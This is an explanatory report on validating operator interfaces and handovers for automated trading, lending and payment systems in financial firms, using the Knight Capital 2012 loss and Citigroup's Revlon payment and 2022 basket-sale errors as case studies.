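# Testing and validating the human-machine interface of autonomous decision systems in financial firms

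## What is tested when a person must take over from an automated system

Banks, brokers and insurers use *autonomous decision systems*, software that trades, lends and pays without a person approving each decision beforehand. The term also covers systems that ask for approval only in some cases. The *operator* is the member of staff who watches, approves, corrects or stops the system in daily work. The *interface* is everything through which the operator and the system act on each other: screens, alerts, approval forms, stop controls and the procedures that go with them. A *handover* happens when a decision, or control of the whole process, passes from the system to a person, either by plan or in an emergency.

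To find out whether its operators can complete a handover before serious damage occurs, a firm can give them realistic faults on the interface they normally use and measure what they do. Evidence of this kind is called *interface validation*. It has become more important as firms give more work to AI, a development that supervisors have addressed in documents such as the Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026).

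### Three systems and their operators

An *execution algorithm* buys or sells a fixed amount of a currency or security on a trader's instructions. It splits a large "parent" order into many small "child" orders and sends them to the market over time. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), in *FX execution algorithms and market functioning* (2020), estimated that such algorithms handle 10–20% of spot currency trading, or roughly $200–400 billion a day. The trader sets price limits, start and stop times and speed. Most algorithms also let the user amend, suspend, resume or cancel an order while it runs, according to slides by BNP Paribas (2019). Trading Technologies' *Algo Dashboard*, a commercial monitoring screen, lists the running parent orders. The operator can use it to pause, cancel or resume one algorithm or all of them and to edit an order's price or quantity. It cannot launch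 an algorithm or change its input variables, so an operator who suspects a wrong input can halt the algorithm there but must correct the input elsewhere.

A *credit-scoring system* uses the data on a loan application to estimate how likely the applicant is to repay. In a common arrangement, the lender sets two cut-offs. The system approves applications above the upper one, declines those below the lower one and sends the rest to a credit officer. The officer sees the application, the score and perhaps the main factors behind it, and can approve, decline, ask for more documents or change the amount. The officer never sees the applications that the system decided alone. If the system wrongly scores self-employed applicants below the lower cut-off, for example, the only sign the officer gets is that fewer of them appear.

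An *AI agent* is an autonomous decision system that uses an AI model to plan steps and operate tools in pursuit of a goal. The New York bank BNY had over 100 "digital employees" by October 2025, some working on payment repairs, according to Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025). Microsoft, one of the bank's suppliers, describes one in its case study *The making of a frontier firm*. This agent reads the vendor's address on a cross-border payment, queries a mapping service to determine whether "York" is in the United Kingdom, South Africa or Western Australia, checks the country code and submits the corrected payment to a human reviewer. Validations that once took five or six minutes now take under 30 seconds.

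BNY's agent does not release the payment. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reported a similar limit at large US banks, where customers' own agents can see accounts but cannot move money by themselves. An agent with authority to release payments might send those below a set amount by itself and queue larger ones for approval. Its operator would then need both an approval queue and an overview of payments already sent. BNY's managers have a roughly similar overview in a live dashboard that shows processed volume, cycle times, missed transactions and approval outcomes.

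### Four forms of handover

| Form | What happens | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | The system prepares a payment, loan or trade and waits for a yes or no | The item waits |
| Referral of a doubtful case | The system settles most cases alone and passes on the ones it cannot settle reliably | The referred case waits; all others go through |
| Takeover during operation | The operator corrects a running process or continues it by hand | The system carries on, rightly or wrongly |
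| Emergency stop | The operator halts the system at once with a *kill function* (or kill switch), for example by cancelling all open orders | The fault continues and losses may grow |

Approval before action is a *human-in-the-loop* arrangement, in which a person must approve an output before it takes effect. Takeover and emergency stop belong to *human-on-the-loop* arrangements, in which the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. Referral combines the two, because the person is in the loop only for the referred cases.

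A trial of an approval screen has to measure the share of wrong items the operator stops, because an inattentive approver lets them through by clicking yes. An inattentive monitor does nothing, so a trial of monitoring has to measure how long the operator takes to intervene. Referral works only if the system detects when it is uncertain. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), lists reliance on this among the false assumptions about oversight and adds that even a system that registers high uncertainty may carry on if its designers gave it no mechanism for deferring to a person. A test of referral therefore needs to include cases that the system should have referred but did not.

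### Five steps, and how each can fail

In every handover, the operator must notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do, act, and confirm that the action worked. For example, a payment agent might load a corrupted supplier file and start sending correct amounts to the wrong accounts.

One test is whether the operator notices that the system is failing. If it were sending wrong payments, volume and cycle times on a dashboard like BNY's would still look normal, because wrong payments go out as fast as right ones. Approval outcomes would change only if reviewers were already rejecting the bad items. The operator may also not be looking. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on a phone. EDPS cites the case against the belief that a person on duty is ready to act.

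*Understand.* An alert about a rising number of complaints does not show whether the fault lies in the agent, the supplier file or the bank's own records, and each fault needs a different remedy. More information does not always help. University of York's *Considering human/machine interaction*, a guide that draws on interviews with air traffic controllers, warns that too much information at the wrong time can distract people and add to their mental load. The guide also recommends dividing responsibilities clearly between controller and tool, so that controllers can concentrate on the information they need for their own tasks.

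An operator who understands the fault may still decide to let the agent run. Stopping all payments on the day salaries go out also does harm, especially if the firm has no workable *fallback*, a way for staff to do the work while the system is stopped. Operators also need authority they can use in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories. Advisers could formally override the result, but according to EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

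Tests also check whether the person can act. The control may be slow, hard to find or too coarse, or the person may lack permission to use it. The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator, examined ten trading firms and found that some inventories of algorithms did not specify who was approved to operate them. Having to find this out in an emergency could delay the response. BIS noted in 2020 that spot currency trading had no market-wide kill switch, which left the safeguards to each provider and user.

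*Confirm.* A stop does not reverse completed actions. British rules require a kill switch that immediately withdraws unexecuted orders, according to a summary by the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys. Executed trades remain, and somebody has to manage the resulting position. In the payment example, a batch may have left the bank seconds before the agent halted. An operator who assumes that the "stopped" message means nothing more needs doing will not try to recall the batch.

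### Bainbridge and the ironies of automation

The classic account of why people fail at these steps comes from industrial plants. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes a designer who regards operators as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also monitor the automatic system and take over, or call someone who can, when it fails. Bainbridge argues that automation takes away what a person needs to monitor the system and to take over from it.

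Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. It also requires knowledge of how the process behaves, which people acquire by working with it and seeing the results, and hardly at all in a classroom. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the experience of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. A parallel in lending is a credit officer who has only seen referred cases and has little sense of what an ordinary application looks like.

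A takeover also tests whether the person knows the current state of the process. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has only been monitoring lacks this knowledge when the alarm sounds, and must act on minimal information if the situation demands speed.

Monitoring is also difficult for people. Citing vigilance studies from 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Operators therefore need alarms to detect problems, but someone must then notice when an alarm is broken. Making the operator keep a log does not ensure attention, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it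 until the trend is beyond control.

Bainbridge's most serious objection is that an operator who must monitor a computer's decisions has been given "an impossible task". A firm installs the computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, so the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the firm automated because human judgement was not good enough, that judgement is a weak basis for overruling the computer.

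*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is a related problem that affects people who are paying attention. EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, even among experienced radiologists. Putting a human in the loop does not by itself protect against this bias. If the reviewer accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated.

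People also sometimes reject correct outputs. Microsoft reports that reviewers at BNY sent back some of the payment agent's responses out of old working habits, although the responses were not wrong. The *override rate*, the share of outputs that operators change or reject, is therefore a poor measure on its own. A low rate can mean that the system is good or that the reviewer is inattentive. To distinguish the two, a firm can use *seeded cases*, known errors placed in an operator's work to see whether the operator catches them.

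Bainbridge's short paper is about process plants, and its passages on manual dexterity apply poorly to finance, where the work does not depend on manual skill. Its passages on knowledge, awareness and vigilance seem to concern memory and attention in general, and they have held up. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of three fields in which technology plays a critical role, concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained. Bainbridge's remedies are usable in finance too. The response must be automatic if a failure runs its course within seconds, but if operators have minutes, they can manage with responses they have practised on a realistic simulator until they are second nature. She also warned against artificially raising the rate of computer failures to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system.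 Likewise, a firm that seeds too many cases will change the behaviour it wants to measure.

### Model validation, control testing and interface validation

People in financial firms often use the word "validated" for three different things.

*Model validation* tests how well a model predicts by comparing its predictions with outcomes in data that the developers did not use. For instance, about one in twenty applicants with an estimated default risk of 5% should default.

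In *control testing*, engineers check whether a control works technically. They press the stop button in a test environment and confirm that the open orders disappear, or enter a payment above the limit and confirm that the system blocks it.

Interface validation asks whether the operator can use the control in time.

*Software validation and artificial intelligence in finance*, a Bank of England staff working paper (Bakkar, Chakraborty, Jung and colleagues, 2021), distinguishes three established kinds of software risk, but its definitions do not mention the person at the screen. Model risk arises when a firm implements a model incorrectly or relies on assumptions that do not hold. Technology risk is the risk that code, processing capacity or networks do not operate as intended. Data risk arises from faulty inputs. Bakkar and colleagues expect AI to make the three hard to keep apart.

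Model validation does not measure how well the operator catches errors, and a more accurate model may make the operator worse at it. An agent that handles 10,000 payments a day with 99.9% accuracy makes ten errors a day. Validating the agent does not test whether a reviewer who has just approved 900 correct payments will spot the next wrong one. At 99.99% accuracy, the agent makes only one error a day, so the reviewer gets even less practice in finding them. Bainbridge similarly concluded that the most successful automated systems in industrial plants, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

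Similarly, a stop button that cancels every order within a second passes its control test. But if the *time budget*, the time between the start of the fault and unacceptable loss, is ten minutes, the button won't prevent that loss when the operator needs twenty minutes to decide to press it.

The separation also helps the firm, because it can study the operator before the model exists. The University of York team did this with the Wizard of Oz technique, in which a hidden person plays the part of the machine. Air traffic control staff worked with two interactive prototypes, and many participants forgot about the hidden person or assumed that the automation was real. A lender could test a referral screen on its credit officers in the same way. The results would help it design the screen but could not replace a trial with the finished one.

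### Who does the testing

Financial firms commonly divide this work among three groups. The trading desk, or the lending or payments department, that runs the system tests it first and is responsible for it day to day. An independent risk function, often alongside compliance, sets standards and challenges the results. Internal audit later checks whether both groups did their jobs, and reports to the board.

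The published findings of the FCA's review of ten firms do not mention any trials of how well operators respond to a fault. The good testing practice they describe is for the algorithms: simulations with data from stressed markets, checks of the connection to each trading venue, and small pilot trades under close scrutiny. Some firms relied on the risk function to drive the self-assessment of their trading controls, and some had external auditors review it. At some firms, compliance staff knew too little about algorithmic trading to challenge it effectively.

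Interface validation can easily end up without an owner, since model validators are responsible for the model and technology staff for the button. The business, the risk function and internal audit could sensibly share it. The business has to release operators from daily work for the trials. The risk function should choose the faults and set the pass mark, because a desk that wants its system approved has a reason to prefer easy faults. Internal audit can then check that the participants were ordinary operators, including those on the night shift, and that the records match what happened. A firm that buys its system cannot leave this work to the vendor. The FCA found that firms with third-party algorithms relied on their vendors' simulations, but a simulation at the vendor does not involve the firm's own staff or procedures.

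## Knight Capital, 2012: staff who could not identify or stop a faulty trading system

Knight Capital Americas, a broker in Jersey City, handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares in 2011 and 2012. On 1 August 2012, one of its automated systems began making huge volumes of trades that no customer had asked for. Senior staff saw the positions building up when the market opened, but the system went on trading for about 45 minutes and the firm lost more than $460 million. Knight's staff managed the first of the five steps in a handover, noticing the problem, but they could not work out what was wrong and had no instructions for stopping the system before they had found the cause.

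Most of the public record comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings. Press reports from August 2012 add clock times that are not in the order, some of them from anonymous sources.

### The old code on the eighth server

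The system was an order router called SMARS, which received parent orders from other parts of Knight's trading platform and sent child orders to exchanges and other venues. An old function in the router, Power Peg, had used a running count of shares traded to stop sending child orders once it had filled the parent order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 the firm moved the counter to an earlier point in the program. It did not retest Power Peg afterwards, so it did not discover that the function would now send child orders indefinitely.

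In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for the Retail Liquidity Program, a New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) scheme for small investors' orders due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused its flag, a marker on an order that switches a function on. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. Knight had no written procedure that required a second technician to check the installation, and nobody did. The flag would now start the new function on seven servers but Power Peg on the eighth.

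### The morning of 1 August

The first signs were emails that an internal system began sending to a group of Knight staff at about 8:01 a.m., while SMARS was processing orders for pre-market trading. The emails reported an error, "Power Peg disabled". The system had sent 97 of them by 9:30, when the market opened.

When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth sent child orders in rapid sequence for every flagged parent order it received, regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's order system recorded that the parent orders had been filled but did not pass this information to SMARS.

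The effect was soon visible outside the firm. *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown*, by Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, reports that NYSE volume that morning was 12% above the average of the previous seven days in the first minute and 116% above it by the third. The exchange's chief executive said the exchange contacted Knight "within minutes". A press report reposted on Slashdot puts the call at about 9:35 and says that Knight's traders and their supervisors had trouble locating the problem in their systems. They looked through eight sets of software before they understood what had happened, according to two people quoted in Bloomberg News' *Knight Trading Loss Linked to Dormant Software*.

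Volume peaked at 9:58 at six times the recent average and was nearly back to normal at 10:15. It is unclear who ended the trading. The SEC wrote only that Knight stopped sending the orders, but according to the report on Slashdot, the NYSE called several times before deciding to shut the firm off.

By then Power Peg had executed more than 4 million trades while processing 212 customer orders, roughly 19,000 trades per order. Knight had traded over 397 million shares in 154 stocks. It held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in the other 74. In its press release, the SEC (2013) gave 4 million as the number of orders sent, but its administrative order gives that figure as the number of executions and describes the number of orders sent only as "millions".

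### The emails and the position screen

The 97 emails named both the router and the function at fault, an hour and a half before the damage began. Nobody acted on them because Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read messages of this type when they arrived. Nobody used them after the market opened either, when the technology team was searching for this information. The wording may have contributed, because Knight had not used Power Peg for nine years and a message that it was "disabled" could easily be mistaken for a description of its normal state.

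Knight's main tool for monitoring risk was a screen called PMON, which displayed positions after the trades took place. When the market opened, senior staff saw on PMON that a large volume of positions was building up in the "33 Account". This was a holding account for several kinds of positions, including trades that Knight's systems could not match to an open customer order, and it had a gross position limit of $2 million.

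PMON did not display that limit, so staff had to remember each account's limit to recognise that it had been exceeded. The screen generated no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure and was not connected to order entry, so exceeding a limit did not stop any orders. It also fell behind and produced inaccurate reports when volume was high, as it was that morning. Because the 33 Account mixed positions from different sources, staff who saw it growing could not quickly tell which system was responsible.

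Knight gave its staff the monitoring task that Bainbridge had called impossible, and PMON lacked the alarms she considered necessary. The firm already had the technology to do better, since one of its trading groups automatically shut down certain strategies when their profit and loss passed set limits.

### The repair that spread the fault

The technology team looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. They suspected the new software that had gone live that day, so they removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Undoing the latest change is a sensible first response to most software failures, but here incoming orders still carried the flag, and without the new code, the flag started Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC's order does not give the time of the removal, so it is unclear how much the removal contributed to the climb to the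 9:58 peak.

The SEC found that Knight had no supervisory procedures to guide staff through a serious incident and none for halting its router, SMARS, when it behaved abnormally. It concluded that the technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. The findings do not establish whether Knight lacked a single control for doing this or had one that nobody used. Several traders told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that such a control was standard, and one analyst said that every firm he had worked for had an automatic kill switch.

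The decision to stop was also harder for Knight than for many of its competitors. Knight was a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell at all times. In Fortune's *Why Knight won't be the only one* (2012), Bernard Donefer, a professor of information systems, explained that market makers have to stay in the market and may withdraw only for a major error, whereas a high-speed trader can pause whenever something looks odd. Knight's staff therefore had to judge within minutes, using an unreliable screen, whether this error was major. Disconnecting only the router, SMARS, might have been easier than closing the whole firm, since SMARS accounted for about one percent or slightly more of US share trading and Knight as a whole for ten. But staff could not choose to do that until they knew that the router was the source.

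### Ten million dollars a minute

A loss of $460 million over 45 minutes averages $10.2 million a minute, or about $170,000 a second. *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (Popper, 2012) reported Knight's first estimate, $440 million, the day after the loss. *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (Wagner, 2012) gives $461.1 million, from the quarterly results. Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-K*, the parent company's annual report for 2012, lists a trading loss of $457.6 million, or $468.1 million with related legal and professional costs. The differences hardly matter here, because all of these figures average between $9.8 million and $10.4 million a minute.

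To turn the rate into a time budget, a firm has to decide how much it can afford to lose. Two figures in the annual report can serve as benchmarks. Knight had lost $35.4 million on the botched stock market launch of Facebook in May 2012 and survived without a rescue. At the average rate, the router lost that much in three and a half minutes. It lost the equivalent of Knight's entire pre-tax profit for 2011, $187.1 million, in about 18 minutes.

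Suppose that Knight had set its limit at the Facebook loss. If staff needed one minute to notice the fault and another to carry out and confirm the stop, they would have had 90 seconds to understand the problem and decide, too little time to search eight sets of software. A workable procedure would have had to let the operator disconnect the router before looking for the cause. It also could not have depended on a call from the exchange, which came after about five minutes.

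The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, but the rate varied. Much of the loss seems to have come from selling shares whose prices Knight's own buying had pushed up, Popper explained. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%. The router traded less in the first minutes than later, so an early stop would probably have kept the loss below $10 million a minute. A firm calculating its time budget should look at how fast an unwanted position can grow and what it would cost to get rid of it. It should not count on having the trades cancelled. The NYSE cancelled trades in only six of the 140 stocks it reviewed, according to Bloomberg News.

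No manual procedure would have been fast enough to enforce the $2 million limit on the 33 Account. The unwanted positions totalled $6.65 billion and grew by an average of nearly $150 million a minute, so the account would have passed its limit in about one second. Only an automatic block can enforce such a limit, which leaves operators to handle the faults that the block does not detect.

Knight had five days to find new capital. On 6 August a group of investors put in $400 million in exchange for most of the company, and in July 2013 Knight merged with a competitor, GETCO.

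### Tests that would have exposed the failures

| Failure | Test that would have exposed it | Would an interface test have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| One of eight servers lacked the new code | A second technician compares the code on all eight | No |
| Power Peg could no longer tell when an order was full | Programmers retest it in 2005, after moving the counter | No |
| No control compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it | Engineers make a test router send duplicates and see whether anything blocks them | No |
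| The $2 million limit did not stop orders | Engineers push a test account over its limit | No |
| Staff did not read the error emails | Testers send a seeded error email before the opening and time the response | Yes |
| PMON lacked limits and alerts and fell behind | Operators watch a replay of a very busy morning and report when an account passes its limit | Yes |
| The 33 Account mixed positions from several sources | Operators trace a growing position to its source against the clock | Yes |
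| Staff had no guidance on when to disconnect the router | Staff carry out a timed drill from the first sign to the confirmed stop | Yes |
| The repair spread the fault | Technicians rehearse the removal of the new code on test servers that receive flagged orders | Only if the drill includes the repair |

Of the interface tests, only the seeded-email test could have helped prevent the incident, because the real emails arrived before the market opened. The SEC considered that a procedure for monitoring those emails could have prevented the incident entirely, as could a simple double-check of the installation. The other drills test what staff do once faulty trading has begun. Even if every operator had passed them, Power Peg would have started at 9:30 and Knight would probably have lost millions before anyone could react. The timed drill could have shortened the incident and so avoided most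 of the loss.

Testers can drill operators without guessing what will cause a fault. This matters because nobody in July 2012 would have written a scenario about a function that the firm had abandoned nine years earlier. Testers can make an unexplained position grow in an account and see whether the staff on duty recognise it, whom they call and how long they take to cut the connection. The head of the SEC's market abuse unit recommended a similar way of thinking when he said that brokers must ask, for each component, what would happen if it malfunctioned and what would limit the harm.

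Knight had also received a warning. In October 2011, it used test data in a weekend disaster-recovery exercise, and one trading desk mistakenly kept using the data when the market opened on Monday. The desk's automated quotes cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the controls on that system and added an item to a checklist, but it did not examine whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

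### The market access rule and the yearly review

Rule 15c3-5, the *market access rule*, applies to brokers that have direct access to US trading venues or provide it to others. The SEC adopted it in November 2010, and Knight had to comply with its first requirements from July 2011. The rule's text, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires controls that reject erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders above pre-set credit or capital limits. The broker must also keep a written description of its controls.

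The Knight case was the first the SEC brought under this rule. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate control at the last point before orders reached the market, and no firm-wide capital limit that could stop them. Knight's other violations included poor procedures for installing code and responding to incidents, an incomplete description of its controls, inadequate reviews and a defective certificate from its chief executive. The SEC also found breaches of separate rules on short selling. It censured Knight, fined it $12 million and required it to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. Knight lost the amount of the fine about every 70 seconds, on average, during the incident, so the trading loss was a far stronger financial reason to fix the controls than the fine.

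The broker must review its market access business at least once a year to make sure its controls and supervisory procedures are effective overall. It must follow written procedures for this review, document it and keep the records. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls and procedures comply with the rule and that the review took place. The eCFR, the government's online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, still lists the rule.

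Knight's first assessment mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. The reviewers did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or the consequences of relying on a screen without alerts. Staff disagreed on whether some of the review procedures required them to evaluate the controls or only to identify them. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but he believed he was certifying compliance itself. Eight senior employees had signed a report to him that contained a similar error.

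The rule does not expressly require trials with operators or, as European rules do, a kill function. Its most specific provision on what staff must see requires that surveillance personnel receive immediate reports of executed trades. Knight's staff received a great deal of information that morning, but it did not help them in time. The duty to review effectiveness is a better reason for a firm to test its operators, because reading the procedure for disconnecting a router is no evidence that the people on duty can carry it out in time.

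## Citigroup, 2020 and 2022: approvals and warnings that did not prevent errors

Nobody at Knight had a chance to approve or reject the faulty orders before they reached the market, but Citigroup's staff had that chance with a loan payment in August 2020 and a share sale in May 2022. Three employees approved the payment, and a trader clicked through hundreds of warnings about the sale. A person, not an autonomous system, made the original mistake in both cases, but firms now use the same kinds of approvals and warnings to check autonomous systems' actions before they take effect.

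### The Revlon payment

Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. In August 2020, some lenders were exchanging their shares of the loan for a new one, and Revlon decided to pay all the lenders the interest they had earned so far. The principal, about $894 million, was not due for another three years and had to stay in the bank.

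Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, made it awkward to pay only the interest on Revlon's loan, as the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit explained in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022). The easiest way, and perhaps the only way, was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then direct the principal to a "wash account", an internal account that keeps the money in the bank. Flexcube sent payments out by wire by default. To override this for the principal, staff had to enter the wash account in three fields: Principal, Front and Fund.

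Citibank required three people to handle such a payment, a procedure it called "six-eye" approval. A "maker" entered the payment, a "checker" reviewed it and an "approver", in this case a senior manager in Delaware, made the final check. The maker filled in only the Principal field. Judge Jesse Furman, who tried the case, found that the three employees believed this was enough, although the Flexcube manual listed all three fields. The field's name encouraged the mistake, because they wanted to keep the principal in the bank. The checker and the approver saw the wash account where they expected it and approved the payment.

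Flexcube then displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, with a prompt to continue. The warning gave no amount, and it would also have been true of a correct entry, because the interest was meant to leave the bank. Flexcube wired the lenders the full principal and about $7.8 million in interest. Staff discovered the error the next day, and the approver at first blamed a software fault.

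Furman ruled in 2021 that the lenders who had refused to return about $500 million could keep it. The appeals court vacated that judgment in September 2022 because the lenders had notice of the mistake and the loan was not yet due. Citibank settled with all ten lenders that December, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*.

### The equity basket of 2 May 2022

Two British regulators investigated the share sale and published their findings in the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024). The Prudential Regulation Authority is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and the largest investment firms.

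On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares to hedge a client's trade. The order screen had separate fields for the basket's value in dollars and the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so this created an order to sell 349 stocks for $444 billion.

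The trader checked the total in a field that took the index price from an external data feed. The feed was unavailable, so the software used a price of −1 and the field displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale. Other fields on the same screen displayed the correct total, but the trader did not check them.

At 08:56 a pop-up opened with 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. *Hard blocks*, limits that a trader cannot override, produced 65 of the warnings, and *soft blocks*, which a trader can override, produced the other 646. The pop-up's two buttons were "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all". The only warning about the size of the whole basket was at the bottom of the list, and it said that the software could not find the value because market data were missing. The missing index price thus seems to have made the figure that the trader checked unreliable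 and disabled the warning that should have corrected it.

The trader overrode the warnings, and the hard blocks cancelled 58 orders worth $248 billion. A final pop-up then correctly displayed the total value of the remaining 291 orders, about $196 billion. This was more than 3,000 times the intended amount, but the trader clicked "OK". The first orders reached the trading algorithm at 08:56:40, so the trader dealt with both pop-ups in 40 seconds at most. Reading the 711 warnings at one per second would have taken almost 12 minutes.

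| Limit on the London desk's order screen | Type | Threshold | Effect on 2 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of one order | Hard | $2 billion | Cancelled 58 orders, together with the limit on shares |
| Number of shares in one order | Hard | 200 million | See above |
| Value of one order | Soft | $50 million | Trader overrode it |
| One order as a share of the stock's average daily volume | Soft | 30% | Trader overrode it |
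| Value of the whole basket | Soft | $100 million | Trader overrode it; the warning gave no value |
| Value of the whole basket | Hard | None | None |

Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, and by 2022 the limit was $4 billion. The FCA concluded that the same block in London would have prevented the incident.

### Fourteen minutes of selling

The surviving orders went to an execution algorithm that was to spread the sale over the day in line with normal trading volume. Automatic controls rejected seven orders and later suspended 242 more. The algorithm nevertheless sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest at 09:10:30. This was 0.3% of the basket as entered, but 24 times what the trader had intended to sell. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares was just over 4% below its previous close.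 Citigroup lost $48 million, or about $3.5 million a minute, roughly a third of the rate at Knight.

Two teams were supposed to notice such a fault. The team that normally monitored the bank's own algorithmic orders was on leave and had handed over at 08:48 to a desk that usually watched clients' orders. Between 08:56:40 and 08:56:46, 284 alerts appeared on this desk's screen, one for each order above $25 million. Its staff could see from the display that all the orders came from one trader, but they did not pass the alerts on. While prices fell, they answered clients' questions about the market, called other trading desks and read newswires to find the cause. A senior manager told them that it was Citigroup's own order after the trader had cancelled it.

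A separate team monitored for signs of disorderly markets, but its software had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, about 34 minutes after the selling began and 20 minutes after it ended. It received no reply and followed up four hours later.

The trader found the error by chance. At 09:07 he or she opened the firm's risk positions in a different system to check whether a junior colleague had booked the client's trade correctly. The trader expected a long position in European shares but saw a large and growing short one. The trader then returned to the order screen, found the mistake and cancelled the order after several attempts. Noticing the problem took more than ten minutes, and the rest of the handover took another three and a half.

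The FCA fined the brokerage £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA's fine also covered wider weaknesses in trading controls since 2018. BaFin, the German financial regulator, fined a German subsidiary €12,975,000, a penalty that Banking Dive linked to the same incident. The British fines alone exceeded the trading loss from the incident, whereas Knight's fine was small compared with its loss.

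### Testing whether approvers are independent

Three-person approval is much less safe than it appears if all three people can make the same mistake. Suppose each reviewer misses one wrong payment in ten. If their misses are unrelated, all three will miss the same wrong payment in one case in 1,000. If they all miss payments for the same reason, such as a false belief about what the Principal field does, one wrong payment in ten gets through, and the second and third reviewers add no protection.

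A firm can measure the difference by giving each reviewer the same seeded cases without showing them the others' decisions. If two reviewers each miss ten out of 100 wrong payments, they would share about one miss by chance. If they share eight, the second reviewer stops only two of the ten wrong payments that the first lets through. The test should include errors of misunderstanding as well as slips, because three people reading one screen may well catch a mistyped account number but can all share the same wrong idea of how the software works.

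Giving the second reviewer different information might help more than adding a third reviewer. At Citibank, one person could have checked a list of the sums about to leave the bank, where $894 million would have stood out beside $7.8 million. The trader in 2022 recognised the error on a system that displayed positions rather than order instructions. Something similar happened in April 2024, when Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. A payments employee and a second worker missed the error, and a third found it 90 minutes after processing, CBS News reported in *Citi mistakenly credits $81 trillion to customer account*. According to Quartz, the third employee had noticed a problem with the bank's account balances. These two cases do not prove that showing reviewers different information works better, but a firm can run a trial to compare it with adding a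 third reviewer.

### Testing warnings that people can override

Citigroup had evidence before 2022 that its traders did not treat the pop-up as a serious warning. In November 2020 a trader on the same desk closed it and sent a basket to the market. The trader explained that the pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. This time a software update had caused a real fault by applying clients' price limits to the bank's own trades. The loss was minor. Three months earlier, internal auditors had reported that nobody was monitoring whether traders overrode soft blocks appropriately, including on this order screen.

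A trial that shows a trader one warning on a quiet afternoon tests whether the wording is clear, but not how the trader responds to the fifth pop-up of a morning when the first four were harmless. The firm should first use its logs to measure how often each trader sees a warning, how many lines it contains and how long the trader takes to dismiss it. The trial can then reproduce those conditions and include a few incorrect orders. Dismissal times are useful even without a trial, because a trader who closes a list of several hundred lines within seconds has not read it.

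The firm can also test different designs on the same traders. The FCA criticised the pop-up because traders could override all the soft blocks without scrolling, but if they had to scroll through 40 screens of warnings, they might only learn to scroll quickly. A single line showing that the basket was worth $444 billion, against a limit of $100 million, would probably work better. This is still uncertain, because the trader accepted the final pop-up even though it showed the correct figure of $196 billion.

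Testers should also run trials with missing data. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that Citigroup had tested its controls one system at a time and never followed a trade through all of them, although the regulator's rules require full testing of algorithmic trading systems. A trial that started at the order screen with the price feed switched off could have revealed the misleading −58,000,000 and the basket warning that showed no value.

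Firms that use hard blocks still need such trials. Citigroup added a $4 billion hard block on baskets in London 11 days after the incident and lowered the limit for a single order from $2 billion to $250 million. An error that multiplied the intended $58 million by 50 would produce a basket of $2.9 billion, which is below the new basket limit. Other hard blocks might stop some of its orders, but the firm would still depend on a trader heeding a soft block to stop the basket as a whole. A lower hard block would catch more errors but also stop more legitimate trades, so the firm has to choose a level and test how well people handle the errors below it.

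### How often the same controls worked

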